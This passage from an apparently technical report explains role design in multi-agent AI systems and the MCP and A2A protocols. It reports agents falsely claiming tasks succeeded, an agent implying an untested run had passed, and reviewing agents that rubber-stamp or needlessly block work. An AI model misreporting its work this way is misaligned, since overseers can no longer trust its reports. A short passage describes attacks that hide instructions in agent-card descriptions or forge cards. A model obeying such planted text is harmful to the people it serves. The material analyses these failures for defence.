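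ChatDev's original prompt for its code reviewer is a typical role prompt. It contains a title, a list of skills such as fixing bugs, and the customer's task. It ends with the instruction to write "a response that appropriately solves the requested instruction", as do the prompts for the programmer and the test engineer. The reviewer's prompt doesn't specify whether the reviewer may reject the code, what to check, or who decides that the program is finished.

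The shop's payment agent might have a similar prompt: "You pay refunds to customers and work with your colleagues to resolve claims." An agent can follow this prompt exactly and still not know who approves a claim, who checks the amount, whether it may refuse a ruling, or when the claim is closed.

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites Moise+, a 2002 model with separate specifications for an organisation's structure, its tasks, and its agents' permissions and duties. Some later systems could also block forbidden acts or penalise them afterwards. A role prompt, by contrast, mixes tasks and duties in ordinary prose, with nothing to enforce them.

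### Duplicated, missing and misplaced work

Subagents duplicated work in early versions of Anthropic's research system, where the lead agent gave them short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The subagents couldn't coordinate, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them while they worked.

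Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs four things from the lead agent. The entries below are invented examples for the subagent that studied the car industry.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out what caused the 2021 shortage of chips for cars |
| Output format | A dated list of causes, with a source for each |
| Tools and sources | Web search, starting with company reports |
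| Task boundaries | Stop at the end of 2022; another subagent covers 2025 |

Anthropic also added rules about effort to the lead agent's instructions, because early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. The rules call for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Anthropic doesn't report how much duplication the new instructions removed, so its account is better evidence of the failure than of how much the instructions helped. The four fields also don't cover what a subagent should do when its assignment makes no sense, although the lead agent does decide whether the research is finished.

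A skipped step is harder to spot. HyperAgent, the code-repair system described earlier, has an Executor agent that can run tests for the Planner. In the second run in which the Navigator's fix never reached the Planner, the Executor said that the output it had shown was "just an example", but the Planner thanked it for running the test. Apparently no agent had run the test, and no agent was responsible for checking that it had been run.

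In ChatDev, two agents discuss each part of the job until one sends a marker that ends the conversation. Cemri and colleagues saw the chief product officer agent end discussions with the chief executive agent before the two had dealt with all the customer's constraints. They label this as an agent disobeying its role. But none of the original role prompts they publish specifies who may end a conversation, and the software accepted the marker from either agent. This label, part of their MAST taxonomy, also doesn't cover duties that were left out of every role.

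A checker can also check the wrong thing. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, but it had bugs and nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents looked only at whether code compiled or contained leftover "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough checks. A better role description may not be enough to prevent this.

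### Repairing the roles in ChatDev

In the first of two attempted repairs to ChatDev, Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role prompts so that only an agent's superior could end a conversation. The chief executive's new prompt gives it "authority to make final decisions and terminate conversations", and the other prompts set out who reports to whom. The test engineer's new prompt also requires tests of unusual cases and warns against "generic and superficial" tests.

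The second repair changed the order of work. ChatDev had originally moved through its phases once, from design to testing. In the new version, work could return to an earlier phase, and the process ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review or when the number of rounds reached a limit.

They tested both repairs on 32 programming tasks, from a body mass index calculator to a two-player chess game, and on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of short programming problems.

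| Version of ChatDev | 32 programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New role prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New order of work | 40.6% | 91.5% |

These rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 of 32 programs. If the runs were independent, the gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points over the original would each have a standard error of 11 to 12 points, so either could be due to chance. On HumanEval, the original left little room for improvement.

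Even if the gains are real, their cause is unclear. Cemri and colleagues credit the 9.4 points in one place to giving the chief executive agent the final say and in another to better role descriptions, but the same rewrite also made the testing instructions stricter. The new order of work gave the agents extra rounds as well as a clear stopping rule, and the extra rounds might explain the gain.

After the better of the two repairs, 19 of the 32 programs still failed. Cemri and colleagues consider neither improvement substantial and call for deeper changes, including stronger verification and standard ways of communicating. The model stayed the same throughout, so the experiment suggests that a system's success depends partly on how its builders divide the work, but it doesn't show that unclear roles caused most of the failures.

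Their experiment with maths problems is a further reason for caution. The three-agent team described earlier had a Verifier with unusually clear instructions. It had to wait for solutions from both other agents, reject any that relied on invented numbers, and declare the final answer. With GPT-4, the team still did not significantly outperform the original pair. Rewriting the pair's instructions and adding a verification step, without new roles, raised accuracy by five percentage points, to 89.75%.

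### Changing the roles and keeping the model

Yang and colleagues isolated the role prompts more carefully. Their teams had a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, all running on the same open-weight model, and were given up to six rounds to solve a problem. When the Reviewer approved an answer, the team submitted it to an evaluator that had the correct solution. The evaluator either accepted the answer or rejected it with a hint.

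For comparison, all three agents received the same prompt: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." The third agent in line still decided when to submit. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B on 1,600 competition maths problems.

| | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents gave their own answer in the first round | 0% | 97.4% |
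| First graded answer correct | about 80% | about 80% |
| Submissions per problem first answered wrongly | 1.27 | 3.20 |
| Wrong first answers later corrected | 22.2% | 60.9% |
| Final accuracy | 84.6% | 92.1% |

The roles divided the labour, since without them all three agents usually solved the whole problem. But this didn't improve the first answer with any of the three models tested. gpt-oss-120b scored 5 points higher without roles, perhaps because the extra solutions gave it more chances to be right.

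The difference arose after a wrong answer. The team with roles got its first answer wrong on 316 problems, and on 84 of these it never submitted anything, as the Reviewer often withheld approval. A rule in the Reviewer's prompt against approving an answer straight after a rejection explained only 19% of its refusals. When the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted the team's answer in every round, whatever the Reviewer decided, the share of wrong answers that the team later corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3% on 400 of the problems.

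The Reviewer's role was clear enough, but it let the Reviewer control when the team could learn from the evaluator, and that mattered more than how the work was divided. Forced submission was tested in a single exploratory run with one model. The result also depends on an evaluator that knows the answer and can be consulted without penalty. A shop has no such evaluator, and a wrong refund, once submitted, gets paid, so a strict reviewer may be worth having. Yang and colleagues also describe strictness as a trade-off.

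Deleting role prompts can be a misleading way to test whether roles help, because ChatDev-style prompts often carry other information too. In this system, the role prompts also contained the slot for the evaluator's feedback. When the researchers removed the roles and the feedback together, the team corrected only 5.1% of its wrong answers. Without accounting for the lost feedback, this result would have made the roles look useful.

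Enforcing the roles through message formats had mixed results. The Planner's format had no field for an answer, so the Planner never gave one, but a judging model still classified 7 to 19% of the sampled cases as having no real division of labour. Between 8 and 17% of runs never finished because agents kept producing messages that broke the format, and overall accuracy did not improve.

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the description of a single role, an agent that turns other agents' reports into a decision. Eight models played senior roles based on real institutions, first with only a title and a task, and then with a short list of duties added. In one test, agents acting as conference chairs decided whether to accept a paper, given three vague reviews that opposed the real conference's decision and one detailed review that supported it. In another,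 the chair of a parliamentary committee had to report witnesses' claims along with the limits the witnesses had placed on them.

| | Title and task | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs followed the vague majority | 48% | 28% |
| Chairs agreed with a detailed majority that matched the real decision | 99% | 91% |
| Reports dropped both limits from a witness's claim | 47% | 33% |

The list of duties helped, but it also made chairs less likely to agree with a sound majority. Some of the remaining 28% probably comes from the models' own judgment, since chairs that saw only the paper disagreed with the real decision about a third of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored about 20% on both failures with or without the list, so stating the duties seems to matter less for a model that already carries them out. General ability didn't predict the results, though. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models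 on a general capability index but last on the combined score without the list.

The paper test also had two levels of decision, with an area chair making a recommendation and a program chair deciding with access to the same material. With the added duties, the program chair was told to decide independently and to override a recommendation that only counted votes, but it still agreed with the area chair in 891 of 939 cases. Adding a checker achieves little if it almost always accepts what it receives. But Xie and colleagues didn't include a comparison without a hierarchy, so they can't show that the hierarchy caused the failures.

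Anthropic reported in 2026 that changing the prompt "did not make much difference" to swarms of agents that built video games for 12 hours. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, such as programmers and play testers, and another made one agent the chief executive. All the games were bad, so the comparison might have missed a real benefit from clearer roles.

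### Why a role is part of the interface

A developer can read the payment agent's prompt and find nothing wrong with it, even though none of the shop's agents is responsible for asking the manager to sign. She can see the gap only by comparing the agents' roles.

| Step in the refund | Responsible agent |
|---|---|
| Summarise the customer's email | Intake agent |
| Apply the refund rules | Policy agent |
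| Get the manager's signature | None |
| Pay the refund | Payment agent |
| Tell the customer | None |

Overlaps are just as hard for a single agent to detect. Neither of the subagents that studied 2025 supply chains broke its instructions, and neither could have discovered the duplication by checking its own work. Prohibitions also depend on other agents' duties. For example, forbidding the payment agent to contact managers makes sense only if the policy agent has to contact them.

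Anthropic's lead agent wrote all the assignments, so a better lead agent would probably have noticed the overlap, and in such a system the lead agent is a good place to fix the problem. But the defect was in the assignments, and better subagents would not reliably have removed it. In ChatDev and the shop, no agent writes the roles. The chief executive couldn't have kept the discussion open by following its prompt more carefully, because the rules of the exchange let its partner end it.

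Yang and colleagues recommend that a system's specification include who may submit an answer and who sees the feedback. The shop could likewise specify which one agent is responsible for each decision, which agents must be told about it, and what each of them may do if it disagrees. Whoever writes these rules needs to see all the roles at once. When the payment agent belongs to another company, the shop usually can't read its prompt and has to rely on what that company publishes about it, such as the Agent Card that A2A uses to describe an agent.

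## How the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and where it breaks

The shop's payment agent has to use another company's software to pay a refund. The agent can't read that software's code, so it depends on what the company publishes about it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent receives this information and how it uses the tool.

### One refund, step by step

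*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes three parts of MCP. The host is the AI application that runs the agent, such as a chat program or a coding tool. The server is a separate program, on the same computer or elsewhere, that offers tools. The host runs a separate client to manage its connection to each server. The model writes out a tool call, and the host and client handle all communication with the server.

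First, the client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. A payment server might publish this one:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | issue_refund |
| Description | Refunds a customer's order. |
| Input schema | Order (text), amount (number), currency (USD or EUR), all required |

The host puts the entries from all its servers into the model's context, along with the user's request. The model compares the request with the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The host may ask the user to confirm a sensitive action, and then the client sends the call:

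```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "R204817", "amount": 480, "currency": "USD"}}}
```

JSON-RPC is a general format for asking another program to run a function. The number 7 lets the client match the reply to this request. The server runs its code and returns a result, often a line of text such as "Refund issued". The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model generates its next step.

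Software can check only some of what passes between an agent and a server. The call above fits the schema, but a server that reads amounts in cents would still pay the wrong sum, as with the typed record earlier, and reply "Refund issued".

| Part of the call | What software can check | What the model has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | It is on the server's list | Whether this is the right tool |
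| Arguments | Types, required fields, permitted values | Whether the values are right, and in which unit |
| Description | That it exists | What the tool does, when to use it, what else it changes |
| Result | Its form, if the tool has an output schema | Whether the user got what she wanted |

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, counts an MCP call as successful if it parsed, reached the tool and returned without an error, and treats semantic success separately. A reasoning model falsely reported success in 21.7% of 309 tasks, and a non-reasoning model did so in 33.0%. The non-reasoning model also invented 97 tool names in two of the tasks. A server can automatically reject an invented name but cannot detect a false report of success.

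### What tool descriptions leave out

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and an average below 3 counted as a defect.

| Defect | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Limitations not stated | 89.8% |
| No guidance on when to use the tool | 89.3% |
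| Parameters poorly explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples missing or poor | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |

At least one defect appeared in 97.1% of the tool descriptions, but the standard was strict. Missing examples counted against a tool, for instance, although Hasan and colleagues later found that removing examples did not significantly harm agents' performance. The 56% with an unclear purpose are a more serious concern. PayPal's official server described its invoice tool only as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." The 23 servers from official organisations scored no better than the 80 from the wider community.

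The study describes a tool for historical share prices that worked correctly but had an incomplete description. It called for either a period or "start and end" but did not name the two date arguments or give their format. When users asked what happened around last March, the model requested a period of several years, which the description allowed, and the tool returned far more data than the question needed. After the arguments were named start_date and end_date and the date format was stated, the model requested the right weeks.

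A description can also be clear and wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a tool inconsistent if

(F_claimed ≠ F_actual) or (E_actual ⊈ E_claimed)

F is what the tool does, and E is its effects on its surroundings, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. The first condition catches any mismatch in function, while the second catches only effects that the description omits, because a listed effect that doesn't occur is harmless. One of the paper's examples is a weather tool that also saves the city in the user's history, updates a profile and sends the query to an analytics service.

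Shi and colleagues compared the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers and found 9.93% inconsistent, most often because the description listed functions that the code lacked. A developer can cause this accidentally by changing the code without updating the description, and MCP has no built-in check that the two match. The comparison relied on a language model, so the figure is an estimate. To reduce bias, the program prompted the model once to judge whether the two matched and once to judge whether they differed, and ran a third check when the answers conflicted.

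The true state of the ecosystem may be worse. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) argues that most studies use samples that favour working servers. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of their tools lacked MCP's optional safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set. These annotations can, for example, mark a tool as read-only. Hasan and colleagues took their 103 servers from four earlier benchmark studies, so their sample may have the same bias.

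Some defects appear only when a host connects several servers. Duplicate tool names, for example, can cause harm only when one agent sees both tools. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, found repeated names, such as read_file, in about 73% of 10,831 cases. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* raises the same concern about tools from different developers that hinder one another. Descriptions should at least help agents tell such tools apart, since Afsar's random sample contained no near-identical descriptions by different authors.

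### What repairing the descriptions changes

Hasan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the descriptions to fill the gaps, using logs from real calls to write the examples. They then ran agents on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas.

| Model | Success with original text | Success with rewritten text | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
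| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. The first three comparisons are weak, however. To save money, the researchers took the original scores from the benchmark's publication instead of rerunning the agents, and they used a different web search server for the new runs. With GLM-4.5, one of the six areas could not run.

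Only Qwen3-Next-80B ran with both sets of descriptions. It solved 49 tasks instead of 36, a statistically significant gain. It was also the only model that needed fewer steps and the only one given shortened rewrites, because its context window is smaller. The shorter text may have saved steps, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the model.

The gains varied by subject. Finance tasks improved by 15 to 32.5 points with every model. Of the 24 combinations of model and subject, 13 improved and four got worse, though three of those four lost only a single task. Even with the rewritten descriptions, every model failed more than 70% of tasks, so poor descriptions were one obstacle among several. Stronger models than these 2025 ones may cope better with vague text, but no model can learn about an effect from a tool's description if the effect appears only in the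 code.

*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) found that one rewrite by a language model captured most of the available improvement in a production system. The study covered skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads when it needs them, so the result may not carry over fully to MCP tools.

Descriptions have a stronger effect on which tool a model picks. Wang and colleagues collected ten groups of five real servers, with every server in a group doing the same job, and rewrote the description of one server in each group. Over 1,000 queries, GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the Phi-4 model called the same tool in 45% of episodes with one description and 92% with another. Moving the description into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the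 start of a model's context, also changed how often models used the tool.

These preferences are a poor guide to the quality of the tools. Faghih, Wang and colleagues showed in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that editing only a tool's description can drastically increase its use when it competes with others. If the shop connects two payment servers, its agent may prefer the one with the more persuasive description. The shop can avoid this by connecting only one of them.

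### Dead session identifiers

Tool calls can fail even when the description is clear, the model picks the right tool and the arguments are correct. Until July 2026, one cause was how MCP tracked connections.

In the protocol's 25 November 2025 version, a client connecting to a server over the web began with a handshake: it sent an "initialize" message listing its protocol version and the features it supported, and the server replied with its own. The server could also issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request in a header, a labelled line sent before the message itself. The identifier referred to a record on the server, often stored in the memory of the one machine that had issued it.

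Suppose the shop's payment server restarts overnight and loses those records. In the morning, the client attaches the old identifier to a refund request, the server doesn't recognise it, and the call fails. The client retries with the same identifier and fails again. The host still has the tool list it fetched the day before, so issue_refund looks available to the model. A developer who checks the agent sees a connected tool, a sensible choice of tool and correct arguments, but no refund goes out.

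The model isn't at fault, because the identifier travels outside its context, where the model can't read or replace it. The server is right to reject the request, because it has no record of the identifier and accepting it would attach the refund to an unknown conversation.

The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) required the server to reject a dead session identifier with error code 404 and the client to respond by opening a new session. A client that keeps sending the old identifier therefore violates the specification. But every client developer had to implement this recovery correctly, and the situation it handles rarely comes up while testing a new product. The protocol also kept the identifier out of reach of the agent, the one participant that might have tried something else. Taraghi and colleagues list three main sources of faults in MCP systems: the ready-made code developers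 build on, the model, and the server's own code. A rule that requires two programs to keep a hidden record synchronized doesn't fit neatly under any of them.

The same failure could occur without a restart. Large services run several copies of a server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. A request could reach a copy that had not issued its session identifier and so did not recognize it. To prevent this, operators had to route each client to the same copy every time or give all the copies a shared store of sessions.

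Clients could also fail in the opposite way. In *ChatGPT does NOT echo back mcp-session-id anymore*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that ChatGPT had stopped returning the session identifier, although the specification required clients to return it. A server that depended on the identifier could then no longer link a call to earlier ones. This is one developer's account, but it shows how a change in somebody else's client can break a server whose code hasn't changed.

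### The revision of 28 July 2026

The Model Context Protocol project removed the session instead of writing stricter rules for clients. The version it released on 28 July 2026 has no handshake and no session identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the official list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and should also identify the client. A client can ask for a server's capabilities in advance, but it doesn't have to. Any copy of the server can therefore handle any request, and a restart no longer leaves the client with a dead session.

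The refund call now also travels with these headers:

```
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
```

The last two headers repeat information from the message body. They let a gateway, a program that screens traffic on its way to the server, route a request and decide whether to allow it without opening the body. If the headers and body could differ, a request labelled as a harmless search could contain a refund. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) therefore requires servers to reject any request whose headers and body disagree.

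A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the model an explicit handle. In the project's example, the create_basket tool returns a basket_id, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument when it calls add_item. The maintainers say, without giving measurements, that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle, combine it with others and pass it from one step to the next.

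Agents can also pass a handle to each other, whereas a session belonged to one client's connection. The shop's policy agent, for example, can write a handle into the record it sends to the payment agent. If the basket has disappeared, the tool can return that as a result, and the model can create a new basket. But a summary can drop the handle, just as summaries drop approval rules. A model that handles two claims at once can also send the wrong handle, and the schema will accept it because both handles are valid text.

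The revision also changed how a server requests missing information in the middle of a call. Previously, the server needed an open connection to send its question. Now it returns a result marked "input_required" with its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. Supabase, a database company, welcomed this as a way to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that deletes data. The shop's payment tool could likewise refuse to pay until someone confirms that a manager has signed. The protocol doesn't establish who answered, so the shop would still have to check that it was a manager.

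### What the application now has to handle

Copes, in *MCP is now stateless*, separates what the protocol now provides from what developers still have to build, which most obviously includes state. The shop's payment server has to store its baskets or claims where they survive a restart and every copy of the server can reach them. It also has to decide when a handle expires and check that whoever sends one is entitled to use it, because anyone who learns a handle can put it in a request.

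Retries have become easier because the client can resend a failed request to any copy of the server. But if the first call went through and only the reply was lost, the customer may get two refunds. The number 7 in the request doesn't prevent this, because the client uses it only to match replies to requests, and another client may also send a request numbered 7.

The session didn't solve this problem either. The 2025 specification let a server make its reply stream resumable, so a client could reconnect and collect a missed reply, but this was optional. The reliable protection is the claim number from the earlier example, which the payment tool can require as an argument and check before it pays. MCP's annotations also let a server mark a tool as safe to repeat, but more than half of the tools in Afsar's random sample had no annotations.

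The tool also has to handle repeated calls correctly, because the new way of asking questions makes them part of normal operation. If it reserves the money on the first call, it could reserve it again when the client returns with the manager's confirmation.

### What breaks during migration

The project acknowledges that migration takes work, especially for developers who depended on session identifiers. A server that stored a customer's data under a session identifier can no longer look the data up that way. Servers also can no longer show different tools to different sessions, because tool lists may not vary by connection. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on ad tech. Servers that already worked without sessions need fewer changes, and some gain features. Supabase's server was one of these, and under the old rules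 it was hard for it to support asking users questions.

Small protocol details can also cause failures. When a client requests a resource that doesn't exist, the error code is now -32602 instead of -32002, so a client that checks for the old code will misread the reply. Developers who adopted the experimental feature for long-running tasks have to move to a redesigned version. Clients may store a tool list for as long as the server permits, which reduces traffic but can delay corrected tool descriptions from reaching agents.

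Clients and servers will also run different versions of the protocol for some time. An old client opens with a handshake that a server built only for the new version doesn't support, and a new client sends calls without the identifier that an old server expects. MCP's main development kits supported the new version on the day of release, but support is still rolling out across Anthropic's products, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Until both sides have changed, a developer has to support both versions or accept that some connections will fail.

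Future changes to MCP should be less abrupt. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. The new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, and a new standard rule can't become final until the project's conformance suite contains a test for it. The project removed sessions without that notice period, fixing the text of the new version on 21 May and releasing it ten weeks later.

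## How the Agent2Agent protocol passes tasks between agents, and where it breaks

MCP suits a refund that a program can pay in one call, but some work takes longer and needs judgment. Suppose the shop hires a payments company whose agent looks into each refund, asks questions and sometimes declines to pay. The shop's policy agent then has to hand a task to an agent whose model, instructions and tools it can't see. Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises this handoff. The two protocols can work together, since the payments company's agent may use MCP tools to move the money.

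### One delegation, step by step

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer guide, reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card describes an agent, a message carries a request or reply, a task tracks the work, and an artifact holds the result. The delegating agent is the client, and the agent that does the work is the server.

The policy agent's software first fetches the Agent Card, a JSON file that the payments company publishes at a fixed path on its website, /.well-known/agent-card.json. The shop could also get the card from a registry or keep its own copy. The card might contain these entries:

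| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Refund Agent |
| Interfaces, in order of preference | gRPC, version 1.0; JSON-RPC, version 1.0 |
| Capabilities | Streams updates; doesn't send push notifications |
| Skill | "Pays refunds to customers of online shops" |
| Security | An API key with each request |

Each interface combines an address, a protocol version and a binding, which is the form the requests take. The three official bindings are JSON-RPC, gRPC and ordinary web requests that carry JSON. The client uses the first interface on the list that it supports. The shop's software can't use gRPC, so it picks JSON-RPC. The choice shouldn't affect the refund, because the specification requires all three bindings to work the same way.

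The policy agent then sends a message made up of parts, each containing text, the contents of a file, a link to a file, or structured data.

```json
{"message": {"messageId": "msg-31", "role": "ROLE_USER",
 "parts": [{"text": "Please refund this order. The customer has cancelled her card."},
           {"data": {"order": "R204817", "amount": 480, "currency": "USD"}}]}}
```

The role marks a message from the client, even when the client is an agent. The server usually responds by creating a task with its own identifier and a state. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the data formats of version 1.0, defines these states, shown here for the refund:

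| State | What it would mean for the refund |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The payment agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | It is checking the order |
| Input required | It has found two orders and needs to know which one |
| Authentication required | It needs a credential or an approval |
| Completed | It reports that it has paid |
| Failed | An error ended the work |
| Canceled | Somebody called the refund off |
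| Rejected | It has decided not to pay |

A ninth state, "unspecified", covers tasks whose state is unknown. When a task needs input, the policy agent sends it in a message with the task's identifier, and the work continues. An agent can reject a task at the start or after it has begun. The payment agent can now ask for input or reject a task, which it couldn't do when the shop's format allowed only "paid" and "not paid". Completed, failed, canceled and rejected are final states. If the policy agent sends another message to a task in one of these states, it gets an error and has to start a new task.

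When the payment agent finishes, it attaches an artifact, such as a receipt with the amount and date. Artifacts consist of parts too.

By default, the client's request stays open until the task ends or needs something from the client. When calls between agents time out, Ghumare suspects this default, because a program between the two agents may time out before a 20-minute job finishes. The client can instead ask for an immediate reply and then check on the task at intervals, keep a stream of updates open, or have the server send notifications to an address.

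A lost reply can cause a double refund here too, because the server creates the task's identifier and the shop never receives it. Version 1.0 added an operation that lists a client's tasks, so the shop can look for the original task before it repeats the request.

### A valid task with an unclear request

Software on both sides can check that a card has its required fields, that a message has at least one part, and that a finished task stays finished. It can't check that a request includes all the information the task needs. The shop's message would still be valid without the currency, because A2A accepts any JSON in a data part. The payment agent could ask for the currency if it noticed the omission, but the models that Gulati and colleagues tested often failed to ask even when they had a tool for it. If the agent doesn't ask, the task moves from working to completed, and the shop receives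 a well-formed receipt for 480 euros.

The payment agent decides when to mark a task "completed", and no step in the protocol checks the result against the request. The shop has to do that by reading the artifact. The payment agent can also reply with a single message instead of creating a task, which suits a quick question. But if the message is "We'll look into this refund", the shop has no task identifier to ask about later and no state to check.

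A2A handles approvals more carefully. According to Ghumare, an agent that needs a credential or a person's approval moves the task to "authentication required" and explains why. Under the specification, this state alone authorises nothing, and an approval given during one interruption doesn't cover later messages on the same task. The payments company could use the state to wait for the manager's signature, but it would still have to check who signed. A2A also has no standard field for limits on the authority one agent delegates to another.

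The payments company's agent card lists its capabilities and skills. The protocol defines what each capability means, so a server that doesn't offer push notifications, for example, has to answer a request for them with a particular error. A skill consists of a name, a description, keywords and perhaps some examples, and Google Cloud calls it "largely a descriptive concept". The description "Pays refunds to customers of online shops" doesn't specify which currencies the agent handles or what it does about cancelled payment cards, so a model or the shop's own rules have to decide whether this is the right agent for the job.

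MCP's tool descriptions have the same weakness, but outsiders can sometimes check them against the code, as Shi and colleagues did. An A2A server doesn't have to reveal its code, model or tools, so the shop has to trust the card or learn from experience.

The card may also come from an attacker. Ghumare reports two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, or hide instructions in the descriptions for the client's model to read. Version 1.0 specifies how a company signs its card and how a client checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key issued this text and that nobody has changed it since. The shop must still decide whether to trust that company, and even an honest company can sign a vague description.

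### When two versions meet

The shop and the payments company update their software on separate schedules. The project fixed version 1.0 in March 2026, and it differs from version 0.3 in ways that break older programs. Objects in version 0.3 had a "kind" field that named their type. Version 1.0 dropped it, and a program now recognises an object by the name of the field that contains it. The task states also have new names. This is how the payment agent would report a completed refund in version 0.3:

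```json
{"kind": "status-update", "taskId": "task-52", "contextId": "claim-118",
 "status": {"state": "completed"}, "final": true}
```

And in version 1.0:

```json
{"statusUpdate": {"taskId": "task-52", "contextId": "claim-118",
 "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"}}}
```

The "final" flag marked the last event in a stream. A client for version 1.0 has to work this out from the state. The parser, the part of the program that reads incoming data, handles the two forms as follows:

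| Parser | Event in 0.3 form | Event in 1.0 form |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0.3 | Reads "kind", then the state, and closes the task | Finds no "kind" and can't identify the event |
| Version 1.0 | Finds no field name it knows and can't identify the event | Finds "statusUpdate", reads the state and closes the task |

The effect of a mismatch depends on the parser. A strict parser stops with an error that somebody can investigate, but a lenient one skips what it doesn't recognise, so the shop keeps waiting for a refund that the payment agent has already made. The same thing can happen if a developer updates the old client to read "statusUpdate" but still has it check for the state "completed", which will never match "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED".

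This is purely an interface fault. Each program follows its own version correctly, and a better model on either side wouldn't help, because the software fails before any model reads the event.

Clients are supposed to prevent such confusion by naming their protocol version in a header on every request. Servers must treat a request without the header as version 0.3, presumably because older clients don't send one. The source code of one server, *adk-server 0.8.4* on docs.rs, treats an empty header the same way.

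If the shop updates its messages to version 1.0 but a developer forgets the version header, a server that supports both versions applies the old rules. It expects the role to be "user" and each part to have a "kind", and the message has neither. A server that supports only version 1.0 returns an unsupported-version error. A developer who inspects the message body will find nothing wrong, because it is correctly written in version 1.0.

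*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on a Google developer forum, tested clients on versions 0.3 and 1.0 with a 0.3 server, a 1.0 server, and a 1.0 server that also supported the old format. Five of the six pairs worked. The 0.3 client failed with the server that supported only 1.0, before sending any message. It fetched the card and looked for the server's address in the "url" field, but version 1.0 had moved the address into the list of interfaces.

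The test did not cover tasks or the renamed states. Its agent replied to everything with the same greeting, sent as a direct message, so no server created a task. The test also used only the official Python development kit.

Support for the old version is off by default, so the payments company has to turn it on in the server and list a version 0.3 interface on its card. Some clients also keep old cards. For instance, Google's Gemini Enterprise stores a copy of the card when a company registers an agent, and somebody has to replace that copy after an upgrade.

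Version 1.0 is also stricter about replies. Under version 0.3, a payment agent could open a task and then send a separate message such as "One moment, please", and the server accepted it. The version 1.0 server raises a runtime error instead. Ghumare calls this the most common break when developers move working agents to version 1.0.

The mixture of versions will last for a while. In April, Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support for version 1.0 in the company's agent framework for .NET, but the JavaScript kit reached a stable 1.0 release only in July. Quarkus, a Java software project, announced that the Java kit's developers had deliberately dropped support for version 0.3 in their first test release of 1.0. In August 2026, Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, the software company's interface documentation, still described version 0.3, and Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference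 for another Google product, still showed the old card.

### Governance and adoption

Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. In August 2025, IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP and operates under the Linux Foundation. Future breaking changes will go through the Agentic AI Foundation's published technical meetings.

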